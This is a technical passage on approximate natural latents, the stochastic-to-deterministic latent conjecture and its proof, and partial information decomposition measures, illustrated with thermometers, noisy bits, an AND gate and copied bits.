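Explaining the last small part of the correlation increases the redundancy error disproportionately. Leaving 0.007 bits unexplained, or 0.6% of what the readings share, reduces the error by 15%. By contrast, the first small improvements on a constant latent explain dependence at a rate of about 18 bits for each bit added to the redundancy error.

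The two errors are equal when α = ρ/(1+ρ), and both are then

½ log₂((1+ρ)²/(1+2ρ))

This value is 0.085 bits at ρ = 0.5 and 0.183 bits at ρ = 0.9, and it approaches ½ log₂(4/3), or 0.208 bits, as ρ approaches 1. No latent over the two readings can have all its errors below this value, because lowering m below the balanced point forces up the total redundancy error, and therefore the larger of the two redundancy errors.

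The balanced latent has σ = ρ, so W has the same correlation with each reading as the readings have with each other. W therefore behaves exactly like a third thermometer. Each pair of the three shares the same amount of information given the remaining one, so the mediation error and both redundancy errors are equal. For two thermometers from the bucket, a third is a natural latent to within 0.159 bits, and no other latent has a smaller maximum error.

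The curve changes smoothly with ρ, although the July 2026 post describes a sharp threshold, with highly correlated readings sharing rich concepts with little error and weakly correlated ones having nothing worth sharing. Any threshold depends on how we weigh the errors. If only the largest error matters, the balanced latent does better than a constant at every positive correlation. If we minimize the sum of the mediation error and both redundancy errors, the best latent has α = ½ whenever ρ is above ½ and is a constant at lower correlations. The change at ρ = ½ is still gradual, because the best latent contains almost no information when ρ is just above ½.

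### Many features at once

Most observations have more than one feature. Suppose two weather stations each record temperature and humidity. Their temperature readings have a correlation of 0.9, their humidity readings have a correlation of 0.5, and temperature is independent of humidity. (A change of coordinates can put any two Gaussian vectors into this form, with each component of one vector correlated with at most one component of the other.) We must then choose how to divide the permitted mediation error between the features.

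Sula and Gastpar show that the best latent leaves the same correlation, α*, unexplained in every feature it includes, and leaves out any feature whose correlation is below α*. They compare this to filling a container with water, where α* is the water level.

For the weather stations, an exact mediator has a redundancy error of 0.755 bits from each station, the sum of the errors for temperature and humidity. As the permitted mediation error grows, the latent keeps less information about both. Once the mediation error reaches 0.415 bits, about 30% of the information the stations share, the latent contains no information about humidity. The redundancy error from each station is then 0.17 bits, all of it about temperature.

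The balanced point is also higher with two features, at 0.26 bits, so the limit of a fifth of a bit applies only to a single feature. With ten independent features, all almost perfectly correlated between the stations, the smallest achievable error is about 2.1 bits. A tolerance that seems generous for one feature, such as a temperature reading, may therefore rule out every latent for data with many features, such as a detailed picture.

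The introduction to the July 2026 series combines this result with the fact that correlations usually weaken with distance to predict that, as observers move apart, the concepts they share will lose features one at a time instead of blurring. The series suggests looking for this in the representations that neural networks learn. Under the formula, features do disappear one at a time, but they blur first. The best latent contains 0.18 bits about humidity when α* is 0.4, 0.09 bits when it is 0.45, and none from 0.5 onwards, and its information about temperature falls throughout. An experiment would therefore have to look for features that fade to nothing at different points, rather than for sudden losses.

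### Do two observers ever have the same concept?

The post generalizes from the curve, concluding that two observers with different views of the same world "never hold exactly the same concept". In its example, Alice and Bob watch a room through cameras in opposite corners, and any concept available to both has a part that one camera can't reveal. The post applies this to the concepts that people and AI systems might share.

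Wentworth and Lorell consider a slightly different situation, in which each agent predicts both readings. If Alice and Bob each have only one thermometer, they will estimate slightly different temperatures, but they can still both mean the temperature of the water. Someone who can't read the third decimal place of a temperature has the same concept of temperature as someone who can.

The redundancy error limits what the theory can guarantee about translation. If two agents' latents are independent given the data, the argument that a mediator determines a redund also works with stochastic errors. It then shows that the information about the data that one latent has and the other lacks is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. For the best latents at ρ = 0.9, this bound is 0.55 bits, and it stays below 0.63 bits however close ρ is to 1. The theorem therefore allows the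 agents' latents to differ a little, but it doesn't show that they must.

The word "never" is also too strong for observables in general. The sum rule holds for any distribution, and it allows both redundancy errors and the mediation error to be zero if the latent contains exactly as much information as the observables share, as the colour of the bike does. For Gaussian readings with a correlation strictly between 0 and 1, an informative latent must have some redundancy error, but this follows from the noise, not the sum rule.

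The half-bit jump depends even more on the kind of observable. Let X_1 be a fair bit and X_2 a copy that is wrong with probability q. Wyner found the smallest exact mediator for this pair as well. It is another fair bit, of which X_1 and X_2 are both copies, each wrong with probability

a = (1 − √(1−2q))/2

It contains 1 + h(q) − 2h(a) bits about the data, where h is again the entropy of a biased coin. The observables share 1 − h(q) bits, so by the sum rule the error from each is h(q) − h(a). This is 0.171 bits when the copy is wrong one time in ten, 0.020 bits at one time in 200, and 0.003 bits at one time in 2,000. The error falls smoothly to zero as the copy becomes perfect.

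Gaussian readings are always slightly wrong, whereas the clerk's copy is usually exactly right, in which case a second record adds no information. However good the thermometers are, the smallest exact mediator records the temperature about as finely as they can measure it, so a second thermometer always improves the estimate.

The post speculates that minds and other systems use discrete symbols, as in language and the genetic code, partly because of the advantage of exact agreement. The noisy bit supports a weaker version of this idea, since discrete observables can get most of the benefit without agreeing perfectly. But having only a few possible values isn't enough if errors are common. At q = 0.1, the error from each bit is about a third of the information the bits share.

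## Replacing a randomised latent with a function of the data

The best latents for two Gaussian readings are partly random, meaning that someone with both readings can't work out the latent's exact value. Carol's exact bias is partly random in the same way. Such latents can have a small error on the stochastic redundancy condition and an arbitrarily large error on the deterministic one.

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for an answer to this question: if some latent Λ over X_1 and X_2 has small mediation and stochastic redundancy errors, is there also a function of the data, Γ = g(X_1,X_2), for which I(X_1;X_2|Γ), H(Γ|X_1) and H(Γ|X_2) are comparably small? They hoped Γ's errors would be no more than two or three times Λ's.

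If all the errors are zero, a randomised natural latent can be replaced with a function of the data, because the latent is the block label with some noise added, and the label is itself a function of the data. But a pair of observables with a very good approximate latent may have only one block, in which case the label is a constant.

If every good stochastic latent has a deterministic counterpart that is nearly as good, a theory that uses only the deterministic form loses very little. The stochastic form would still be useful for finding latents. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* points out that someone with a dataset can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Any one of the three is then a stochastic natural latent over the other two.

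### Redrawing the latent from one observable

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had a proof in which errors grew by a factor of at most 9. A reader's example helps explain the strategy. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether the person in the room has goose pimples. The temperature might be a good stochastic latent over these two facts, but neither fact reveals it to the nearest degree.

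The proof first replaces the temperature with a new one drawn at random from the temperatures that are likely given the state of the mirror. The goose pimples can't reveal anything more about this new temperature to someone who has seen the mirror, so one redundancy error is now exactly zero. The proof then improves the latent until none of its three errors can fall without another rising. Finally, it merges all the values of the latent that give the same predictions about the mirror. In this example, the result would probably be just two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for the rest. (The example works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures as a clear mirror or a fogged one, since otherwise neither fact reveals the other.)

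The merging step requires one redundancy error to be exactly zero, so the argument depended on the claim that redrawing a latent from one observable doesn't greatly increase its redundancy error from the other. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* stated that the error increases by a factor of at most 9. In Wentworth and Lorell's accompanying numerical results, the new error was at most about four times the sum of the old ones.

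Gillen and Harwood refuted the claim in October 2025 with a counterexample in which the new error is more than 10 times the larger of the two old ones. In a simplified version, two witnesses each record whether someone tossed a coin, and Λ is whether a coin landed heads. Half the time there is no toss, and both witnesses write "no toss". Nearly all the rest of the time, someone tosses a fair coin and both write "toss". But one time in a million, only the first witness writes "toss". The first witness is usually mistaken in these cases, so a coin landed heads in only 1% of them.

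Both witnesses' records are good guides to Λ. Someone who reads "no toss" in the second witness's record is almost certain that no coin landed heads, and is wrong only one time in fifty million. Someone who reads "toss" in the first witness's record gives heads a probability of one half. This is a poor estimate when the witnesses disagree, but the loss is less than 1 bit each time.

Suppose we redraw Λ from the first witness's record. Whenever that record is "toss", the new latent is heads half the time, including when the witnesses disagree. The second record is therefore misleading 50 times as often as before. Each such case carries a penalty of about 19 bits, because someone who reads "no toss" gives heads a probability of one in a million. The redundancy error from the second record rises from 0.19 to 9.7 millionths of a bit, which is 10.5 times the larger of the original errors.

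Gillen and Harwood's counterexample also has two binary observables that rarely disagree and a latent whose value is nearly certain when they do. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it into a family of counterexamples in which the ratio of the new error to the sum of the old ones can be arbitrarily large. If one value of the latent is r times as likely as the other in the important disagreements, this ratio approaches 5(r+1)/11 as the rare events become rarer. For odds of 99 to 1, the limit is about 45.

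The factor of 9 is still too small when mediation is taken into account. In another of their examples, the redrawn latent's error is more than 9.77 times the largest of the original latent's three errors, though only 3.39 times their sum.

Cases like these are hard to find by computer because they need extremely small probabilities, such as 10⁻⁹¹ in one version. Wentworth and Lorell had already come across similar cases but dismissed them as numerical errors. Gillen spent a day looking for such an error before the two of them confirmed the result with exact arithmetic.

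### Why Jensen–Shannon divergence works where KL fails

Part of the claim holds for KL divergence. Let P be the original distribution, and let R be the distribution after we redraw the latent from X_1 and then redraw the result from X_2. In the discussion of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell prove that D(P‖R) is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors. For the witnesses, D(P‖R) is 0.84 millionths of a bit, and this bound is 1.11 millionths.

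But the redrawn latent's redundancy error is D(Q‖R), where Q is the distribution after the first redraw only. KL divergence averages over its first argument, so D(Q‖R) weights outcomes by their probability under Q instead of P. An outcome that is rare under P can have an arbitrarily large log-ratio, so a bound on D(P‖R) does not imply any bound on D(Q‖R).

Two weeks after the refutation, Lorell proved a version of the claim in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

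JS(U‖V) = ½D(U‖M) + ½D(V‖M), where M = ½(U + V)

If a fair coin toss decides whether a sample is drawn from U or V, JS(U‖V) is the information that the sample gives about the result of the toss. It can't exceed 1 bit, because the result of a fair coin toss contains only 1 bit of information. It is also symmetric, and its square root is a distance, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

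Lorell's proof uses this property to get from Q to R in short steps. Call the original Jensen–Shannon redundancy errors ε_1 and ε_2, and let S be the distribution after redrawing the original latent from X_2 alone. Q is at a distance of √ε_1 from P, and S is at a distance of √ε_2 from P, so Q and S are at most √ε_1 + √ε_2 apart. S and R differ only in whether the latent was already redrawn from X_1, and averaging over X_1 can't increase that difference, so they are at most √ε_1 apart. The new redundancy error is therefore at most

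(2√ε_1 + √ε_2)²

The same argument gives a bound of (2√ε_1 + √ε_med)² on the mediation error. Both bounds are at most five times the sum of the three original errors. By contrast, the KL divergence from Q to R can be arbitrarily large even when the divergences from Q to P and from P to R are small.

The table compares the two measures for the witnesses, in millionths of a bit.

| Latent and measure | Error from the first record | Error from the second record |
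|---|---|---|
| Original, KL | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Redrawn from the first record, KL | 0 | 9.69 |
| Original, Jensen–Shannon | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Redrawn from the first record, Jensen–Shannon | 0 | 0.56 |

Lorell wasn't sure whether to switch the whole theory to the new measure. One commenter argued that KL divergence is the natural choice, since it measures how much worse a mind predicts the world when it uses the wrong model. The new measure also can't exceed 1 bit, which is a serious drawback for large systems. A latent that misses a million bits of what two observables share has a mediation error of at most 1 bit, and a latent that misses only a few bits could have an error just as large. The KL errors are mutual informations, and they keep growing as the latent misses more.

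### How much randomness helps with a noisy bit

Without the resampling claim, nobody had a proof for the KL errors, but the evidence still favoured the conjecture. Much of that evidence comes from *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Gillen and Harwood, 2026), which compares the smallest total error of any latent with the smallest total error of a latent that is a function of the data.

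A latent's total error is the sum of its mediation error and both redundancy errors. The latent can always be a constant, which has a total error of I(X_1;X_2), or a copy of X_1, which has a total error of H(X_1|X_2). When X_1 is a fair bit and X_2 is X_1 flipped with probability q, the better of these two is the best function of the data. The next table compares it with the best latent found of any kind.

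| Flip rate q | Best function of the data | Its total error | Total error of the best latent found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Copy | 0.081 bits | 0.067 bits | 1.21 |
| 0.05 | Copy | 0.286 bits | 0.198 bits | 1.44 |
| 0.11 | Copy or constant | 0.500 bits | 0.275 bits | 1.82 |
| 0.20 | Constant | 0.278 bits | 0.252 bits | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | Constant | 0.189 bits | 0.189 bits | 1 |

Randomness helps most where the copy and the constant are equally bad. At q = 0.11, the best latent found equals the bits' shared value about 95% of the time when they agree, and is a fair coin toss when they disagree. Its mediation error is 0.075 bits and each redundancy error is 0.100 bits. Once q reaches ¼, where the correlation between the bits is ½, the best latent found is the constant. The same correlation threshold applies to Gaussian readings.

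A search over observables with three values each found no ratio above about 1.8. Gillen and Harwood tried to turn the pattern into a proof by showing that every latent has a total error of at least some fixed fraction of

min[I(X_1;X_2), H(X_1|X_2), H(X_2|X_1)]

A copy or a constant would then always be good enough, but a commenter showed that this can't work in general. If two strings of 2k fair bits agree in their first half and are independent in their second, the shared half is an exact natural latent. The smallest total error is therefore zero, but all three quantities in the minimum are k bits.

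They also tried treating a random latent as a mixture of deterministic ones. A random draw selects one of several functions of the data, and the latent is that function's value, with no record of which function was selected. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's redundancy errors are at most the average of the functions' errors. The proof needs an inequality in the other direction, to show that the mixture's errors can't be much smaller than the functions' errors. The inequalities they found for this gave a factor that grows without limit in some cases.

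Rounding works well for Carol's coin but isn't a complete answer either. In an example from the discussion of the bounty, the latent is a hidden fair bit, so there is nothing to round. Each observable is a copy of that bit that is wrong one time in ten, and when one copy is wrong, the other is also wrong about half the time. The hidden bit's largest error is 0.091 bits. Replacing it with a copy of either observable raises the largest error to 0.47 bits, more than five times as much, and a constant is even worse. But a function that records only whether both observables are 1 has a largest error of 0.24 bits, about 2.6 times that of the hidden bit.

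This function does well because it divides the redundancy error evenly between the observables. Its total error is 0.479 bits, slightly higher than the 0.472 bits for a copy. A result about total error therefore doesn't establish which function minimises the largest error, although a function's total error is at most three times its largest error.

### A proof with a constant of 1771

In August 2026, Lorell published a proof for any two observables with finitely many values. There is a function Γ of the data such that, for every latent Λ,

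I(X_1;X_2|Γ) + H(Γ|X_1) + H(Γ|X_2) ≤ C [I(X_1;X_2|Λ) + I(Λ;X_2|X_1) + I(Λ;X_1|X_2)]

with C = 1771. The constant is the same for every distribution, however many values the observables can take. Lorell spent about a month working with language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A reader who had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture then connected the proof to it, which rules out the possibility that Lorell had proved a subtly different theorem.

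Others soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96. Lorell's own tests had suggested a true value of around 1.84, but another reader then found that it can't be below about 1.95. Gillen and Harwood's searches hadn't found a ratio that high. The true value is therefore between about 1.95 and 96, and Lorell expects it to be near the bottom of that range.

A reader has also extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on their number. The first version covered only weak redundancy, but a later one also covers strong redundancy and everything in between.

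The theorem matters most when the observables contain a lot of information. Suppose a latent over two detailed pictures has a total stochastic error of 0.001 bits. Then some function of the pictures has a total deterministic error of at most 0.096 bits, even if a constant or a copy of one picture would have an error of thousands of bits.

For small systems, the constant in the theorem's bound is currently too large to be informative. With 1,000 flips in each of Carol's batches, the exact bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees that some function of the flips has a total error of at most 96 bits. A constant function has a total error of 3.88 bits, and the observed proportion of heads, rounded to four binary digits, has a total error of about 1.32 bits.

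### Why the mediation error has to be allowed to rise

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors, so the function it guarantees may have a much higher mediation error than Λ, offset by lower redundancy errors, or the reverse. One reader wanted a stronger result, in which the function has no more mediation error than Λ and its redundancy errors are at most a constant times those of Λ. Claude Opus 5 gave a counterexample that again uses a fair bit X_1 and a copy X_2 that differs from it with probability q.

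Let V reveal X_1 with probability λ and otherwise be blank, with an independent coin toss deciding which. When V is blank, it explains nothing, and when it reveals X_1, it explains everything. Its errors are therefore

I(X_1;X_2|V) = (1 − λ)(1 − h(q))

I(V;X_1|X_2) = λh(q)

I(V;X_2|X_1) = 0

A constant has a mediation error of 1 − h(q), which is slightly too high whenever λ is above zero, so Γ must be a non-constant function of the two bits. The four possible pairs form a loop, 00, 01, 11, 10 and back to 00, in which neighbouring pairs differ in one bit. If Γ takes different values on two neighbours, knowing only the bit they share leaves Γ uncertain, which adds ½h(q) to the total redundancy error. A non-constant function changes at least twice around the loop, so its redundancy errors total at least h(q). This is 1/λ times the redundancy error of V, and λ can be arbitrarily small.

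For example, let q = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. V has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. The constant's mediation error is 0.531 bits, so it misses the requirement by 0.005 bits. Every other function has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, about 100 times as much as V.

V can do this because it randomises between a copy and a constant. As λ goes from 0 to 1, V's errors cover the whole line between the copy's errors and the constant's, while a function of the data has to be at one end or the other. The failed resampling proof used the same device to scale down its redundancy errors, replacing a latent with a blank most of the time. V loses this advantage when the errors are summed, because its total is a weighted average of the totals for the copy and the constant, so at least one of them has a total no larger than V's.

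The counterexample depends on forbidding any increase in mediation error. If the mediation error may rise by a fixed amount η, the constant becomes acceptable once λ is small enough, and the ratio for this family can't exceed (1 − h(q))/η. If the mediation error may double, the constant is acceptable for any λ up to ½, and for larger λ a copy has less than twice the redundancy error of V. Neither relaxed version has been proved for general observables, nor has a version that weights the mediation error differently from the redundancy errors in the total.

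Lorell's proof also gives no practical way to find Γ. If the data take finitely many values, a computer could in principle try every function of them, but there are far too many functions to try for data as large as an image. Lorell did not write the argument out in prose because it is unwieldy, and hopes for a simpler proof that constructs the function. A constant close to the true one would probably help, since an argument that loses a factor of 96 or more may depend on steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true.

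## An AND gate and a pair of copied bits: redundant information about a target

The redundancy condition involves only the observables and the latent under test. The partial information decomposition (PID) adds a target variable Y, which someone wants to know about, and measures how much of the information X_1 provides about Y is also available from X_2. Williams and Beer (2010) introduced PID in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* for problems like this one: a neuroscientist records several neurons responding to one stimulus and wants to know what each neuron reveals by itself, what several of them repeat, and what only the combination reveals. In PID, the observables are called sources.

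### Four parts and three equations

With two sources, the information about the target has four parts. Redundancy (Red) is available from either source alone, unique information (Unq_1 and Unq_2) from one source but not the other, and synergy (Syn) only from both together. Three equations connect them to ordinary mutual information:

I(X_1;Y) = Red + Unq_1

I(X_2;Y) = Red + Unq_2

I(X_1,X_2;Y) = Red + Unq_1 + Unq_2 + Syn

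The joint distribution determines the left-hand sides, which leaves three equations for four unknowns. Once someone chooses a value for Red, the other parts follow:

Unq_i = I(X_i;Y) − Red

Syn = I(X_1,X_2;Y) − I(X_1;Y) − I(X_2;Y) + Red

Raising Red by a tenth of a bit therefore lowers each unique part, and raises synergy, by the same amount. The difference Red − Syn, known as the co-information, doesn't depend on the choice. Neuroscientists had long used it to measure redundancy and synergy, but it can be zero even when both are present. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (Banerjee and Griffith, 2015) gives an example in which the target consists of two bits. Both sources contain the first bit, and the second records whether two further bits, one in each source, differ. There is 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, so the co-information is zero.

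If no part may be negative, Red has to lie within a certain range, which *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) states as a lemma:

I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) − I(X_1,X_2;Y) ≤ Red ≤ min{I(X_1;Y), I(X_2;Y)}

Choosing a value within this range requires a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer's own measure has three properties that later became axioms for any such definition:

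- Symmetry: the order of the sources makes no difference.
- Self-redundancy: the redundancy of a single source is just its mutual information with the target.
- Monotonicity: adding a source never increases redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source determines one already included.

The axioms imply that redundancy is never negative, because adding a constant as an extra source would reduce it to zero. They do not determine its value in most other cases.

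### A latent as the target

PID returns a number of bits, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's condition accepts or rejects a variable. The number doesn't have to be the entropy of anything that an observer could work out from one source. Still, the two approaches can be compared by making the latent the target. With Y = Λ, subtracting the first equation from the third gives

I(Λ;X_2|X_1) = Unq_2 + Syn

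The left-hand side is the stochastic redundancy error from X_1. If both errors are small and no part is negative, nearly all the information the observables provide about Λ must be redundant, whichever measure of redundancy we use.

In the thermometer example, the range above puts Red between 0.979 and 0.989 bits when the target is whether the gas is above 50°C. Red is exactly zero for the lottery result, even though the entropy version of the condition accepted it.

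A latent can have a high Red and still fail the redundancy condition. If the latent is the colour of the bike plus the gloss of the first patch, the colour contributes 1 bit of Red. The gloss is 1 bit of unique information, so the latent has a redundancy error of 1 bit given only the second patch. A constant latent satisfies the condition even though its Red is zero.

### Williams and Beer's measure on an AND gate

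Let X_1 and X_2 be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. X_1 and X_2 together determine Y, which has an entropy of 0.811 bits. If X_1 is 0, Y is 0, and if X_1 is 1, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. X_1 therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average and provides 0.311 bits about Y, as does X_2. Red could be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits without making any part of the decomposition negative.

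Williams and Beer fix the value by looking at each outcome of the target separately. The specific information that X_i provides about the outcome y is

I(Y=y;X_i) = Σ P(x|y) log₂( P(y|x)/P(y) )

where the sum is over the values x of X_i. This is the average reduction in surprise at y for someone who has seen X_i, and averaging it over the outcomes gives the mutual information I(X_i;Y). Their measure, I_min, takes the smaller of the two sources' figures for each outcome before averaging:

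I_min = Σ P(y) min_i I(Y=y;X_i)

When Y is 1, X_1 must be 1, and seeing this raises the probability of Y = 1 from ¼ to ½. The specific information is 1 bit. When Y is 0, X_1 is 0 two times in three, which raises the probability of Y = 0 from ¾ to 1. Otherwise X_1 is 1, which lowers that probability to ½. The specific information is therefore

(2/3) log₂(4/3) + (1/3) log₂(2/3) = 0.082 bits

The average is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.082 = 0.311 bits. X_2 has the same figures, so the minimum is the same and I_min is 0.311 bits. That leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

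This answer is reasonable because a 0 from either source rules out Y = 1, so an observer who sees a 0 learns the same thing about Y from either source.

### The same amount is not the same information

Now let the target be a copy of both bits, Y = (X_1,X_2). Each source provides 1 bit about the target, and the pair provides 2. Since the sources are independent and each reveals a different half of the target, the natural answer is that each provides 1 bit of unique information and there is no redundant or synergistic information.

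I_min, by contrast, is 1 bit. Take the outcome (0,1). Seeing that X_1 is 0 doubles its probability from ¼ to ½, and so does seeing that X_2 is 1. The same is true of every outcome, so each source always provides 1 bit of specific information. The equations then give no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, even though nobody could learn the first half of the target from X_2.

In *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) explain that I_min compares only amounts of information. Observing that X_1 is 0 leaves (0,0) and (0,1), while observing that X_2 is 0 leaves (0,0) and (1,0), so the two observations rule out different halves of the outcomes.

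The same objection applies to a repair for the redundancy condition mentioned in the lottery discussion. A reader gave a formula for the shared part of a latent, which reduced to the smallest of the I(Λ;X_i). PID researchers use this quantity as a redundancy measure called minimum mutual information. If the latent is a pair of independent bits and each observable is a different one of them, half of the latent's entropy is shared according to the formula, although the observables have nothing in common.

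To exclude such results, Harder and colleagues propose a fourth axiom, the identity axiom. If the target is a copy of the two sources, the redundancy must equal the mutual information between them:

Red = I(X_1;X_2) when Y = (X_1,X_2)

The table applies this to two fair bits that agree more or less often.

| How often the sources agree | Information from the pair | I_min | Redundancy under the identity axiom |
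|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time (independent) | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Nine times in ten | 1.47 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Always | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

I_min doesn't respond to the correlation at all. It is right only when the sources are identical.

Harder and colleagues also constructed a measure that satisfies the axiom. Each value of X_1 gives a distribution over the target. Their method replaces this distribution with the closest mixture, by KL divergence, of the distributions given by the values of X_2. It then measures how much information about the target remains, repeats this with the sources swapped, and takes the smaller result.

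For the copied bits, X_1 = 0 leaves (0,0) and (0,1) equally likely. The closest mixture gives equal weight to X_2 = 0 and X_2 = 1, which is the original distribution over all four outcomes, so the redundancy is zero. For the AND gate, X_2 = 0 leads to exactly the same distribution as X_1 = 0, so no information is lost and the redundancy is again 0.311 bits.

*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, for three or more sources, no measure can satisfy both the identity axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms without sometimes producing a negative part.

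### Unique information as an advantage in a bet

In *Quantifying unique information* (2013), Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues start from unique information instead of redundancy. Suppose Alice sees only X_1 and Bob sees only X_2, and both must choose an action whose reward depends on Y. Alice has unique information if, for some set of actions and rewards, she can expect a higher reward than Bob. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes this as requiring Alice to be able to prove she has information that Bob lacks.

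Alice's expected reward depends only on the joint distribution of X_1 and Y, and Bob's only on that of X_2 and Y. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that unique information should depend only on these two pair distributions. The equations then imply the same for redundancy, while synergy may depend on the full joint distribution of X_1, X_2 and Y.

Their definition considers every joint distribution Q of the three variables that has the same two pair distributions as the real one, and picks the Q that makes X_1 least useful to someone who already has X_2:

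Unq_1 = min_Q I_Q(X_1;Y|X_2)

The other parts follow from the equations. Redundancy is I(X_1;Y) − Unq_1, and synergy is the actual I(X_1,X_2;Y) minus its smallest value under any Q.

On the AND gate, X_1 and X_2 have the same joint distribution with Y, so Alice and Bob have the same prospects in every bet. One suitable Q makes the sources identical: both are 0 half the time, with Y = 0, and both are 1 the other half, with Y equally likely to be 0 or 1. This Q preserves each source's joint distribution with Y. Since X_1 gives no information about Y beyond what X_2 gives under Q, the unique information is zero, redundancy is 0.311 bits and synergy is 0.5 bits.

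In the copied-bits example, Alice always wins a bet on the first half of the target, while Bob can only guess. Y determines both sources, so the only Q with the same pair distributions is the real joint distribution. Each source has 1 bit of unique information, and both redundancy and synergy are zero. More generally, the measure satisfies the identity axiom.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that, among continuous measures with no negative parts that depend on the pair distributions in this way, theirs gives the least redundancy and synergy and the most unique information. For the AND gate, the least redundancy is 0.311 bits, which is also the most the equations allow, so every measure of this kind must give that value.

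The assumption of dependence on pair distributions is the weak point of the argument. In the Q for the AND gate, the two independent bits become perfect copies, and critics say the measure overestimates redundancy by creating this correlation between the sources. Without the assumption, the equations would allow an AND gate with no redundancy, 0.311 bits of unique information from each source and 0.189 bits of synergy. But then each source's information would count as unique even though neither Alice nor Bob could use it to outperform the other.

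### Redundancy in the sources and redundancy from the mechanism

Harder and colleagues argue that independent bits can provide redundant information about a target, contrary to an earlier argument by Virgil Griffith. They reason that two observations can change an observer's beliefs about the target in the same way even if neither reveals anything about the other. They call this mechanistic redundancy, because it comes from how the target depends on the sources. Source redundancy is already present in the correlation between the sources. When the sources are independent, any redundancy must therefore come from the mechanism, as Banerjee and Griffith also point out.

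In one of Harder and colleagues' examples, the target is αD_1 + D_2, where D_1 and D_2 are dice and α is a whole number from 1 to 6. If the dice are independent and α is 1, the target is their ordinary sum, and each die provides 0.69 bits about it. A high roll on either die makes a high total more likely, and all 0.69 bits are redundant. As α increases, the target gives more information about which die showed which number, and redundancy falls. At α = 6, every pair of rolls gives a different total, so the target is equivalent to a copy of both dice and the redundancy is zero. If the dice always match, redundancy is 2.58 bits for every α, because either die determines the target. Harder and colleagues don't define the two kinds of redundancy exactly, since it isn't clear how to separate them when the dice match only some of the time.

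The redundancy condition can detect only source redundancy. It depends on the joint distribution of the observables and the latent, so replacing the AND gate with another gate doesn't change which latents over X_1 and X_2 pass. Because the two bits are independent, only a constant passes exactly. The output of the AND gate therefore fails as a latent. Given either source, 0.5 of its 0.811 bits of entropy remain, and this redundancy error equals the synergy.

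So the 0.311 redundant bits don't form a variable that Alice and Bob can both recover. Each of them is certain that Y is 0 whenever their own bit is 0. Both are certain a quarter of the time, and exactly one of them is certain half the time. When Alice sees a 0, she doesn't know whether Bob has seen one too. Either of them could have supplied the same information about Y, but they have no way to agree on a label, whereas they could with the colour of the bike.

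Mechanistic redundancy also has the odd consequence that removing detail from the target can create redundancy. The two input bits determine the output of the AND gate, yet Bertschinger and colleagues' measure gives 0.311 bits of redundancy about the output and none about the pair. A theorem in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is unavoidable. Suppose that a measure is never negative, gives independent sources no redundancy about a copy of themselves, and never decreases when the target gains detail. A gate's output is a function of its inputs, so if the inputs are independent, the redundancy about the output can't exceed the redundancy about the copy, which is zero. Such a measure therefore can't assign any mechanistic redundancy.

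The redundancy condition avoids this conflict because it doesn't count mechanistic redundancy, and removing detail from a latent never makes the condition fail.

### How far the field agrees

Liardi and colleagues compare 19 measures and find no consensus on which is best. All 19 satisfy symmetry and self-redundancy, and 14 satisfy monotonicity, one of them only for two sources. Ten never produce a negative part for two sources. Thirteen assign zero redundancy when the target is a copy of independent sources, but only eight satisfy the full identity axiom. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure satisfies 16 of the properties compared, more than any other measure.

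Some of the disagreement is about what redundancy means. One of the 19 measures counts only the possibilities that both observations rule out. If both copied bits are 0, both observations rule out (1,1), but only the first rules out (1,0) and only the second rules out (0,1). For an outcome y and readings x_1 and x_2, this measure is the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of y increases when someone learns only that at least one of the readings is correct. Ruling out (1,1) raises the probability of (0,0) from ¼ to ⅓, which gives 0.415 bits.

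| Measure | Redundancy, AND gate | Synergy, AND gate | Redundancy, copied bits | Synergy, copied bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 0.311 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Harder and colleagues | 0.311 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.311 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Shared exclusions | 0.123 bits | 0.311 bits | 0.415 bits | 0.415 bits |

Measures defined by a variable that the sources share form another group, and they are the closest to the redundancy condition.

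A defender of nonzero redundancy for the copied bits can also point out that the target is just a variable with four equally likely values. If we renamed them A, B, C and D, we could not tell from the letters that the target has two halves. All 19 measures give the same answer after such a relabelling. Daniel Chicharro has argued that a measure should be allowed to depend on how the target is composed, which would mean giving up this invariance.

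Relabelling the copied bits also leads to a result that rules out a chain rule for redundancy. Mutual information has a chain rule, under which the information about a pair of variables equals the information about the first plus the information about the second given the first, and either variable can come first. Suppose redundancy also obeyed this rule. Let Z record whether X_1 and X_2 differ, and let the target be (X_1,Z), which is a relabelling of the copied pair (X_1,X_2).

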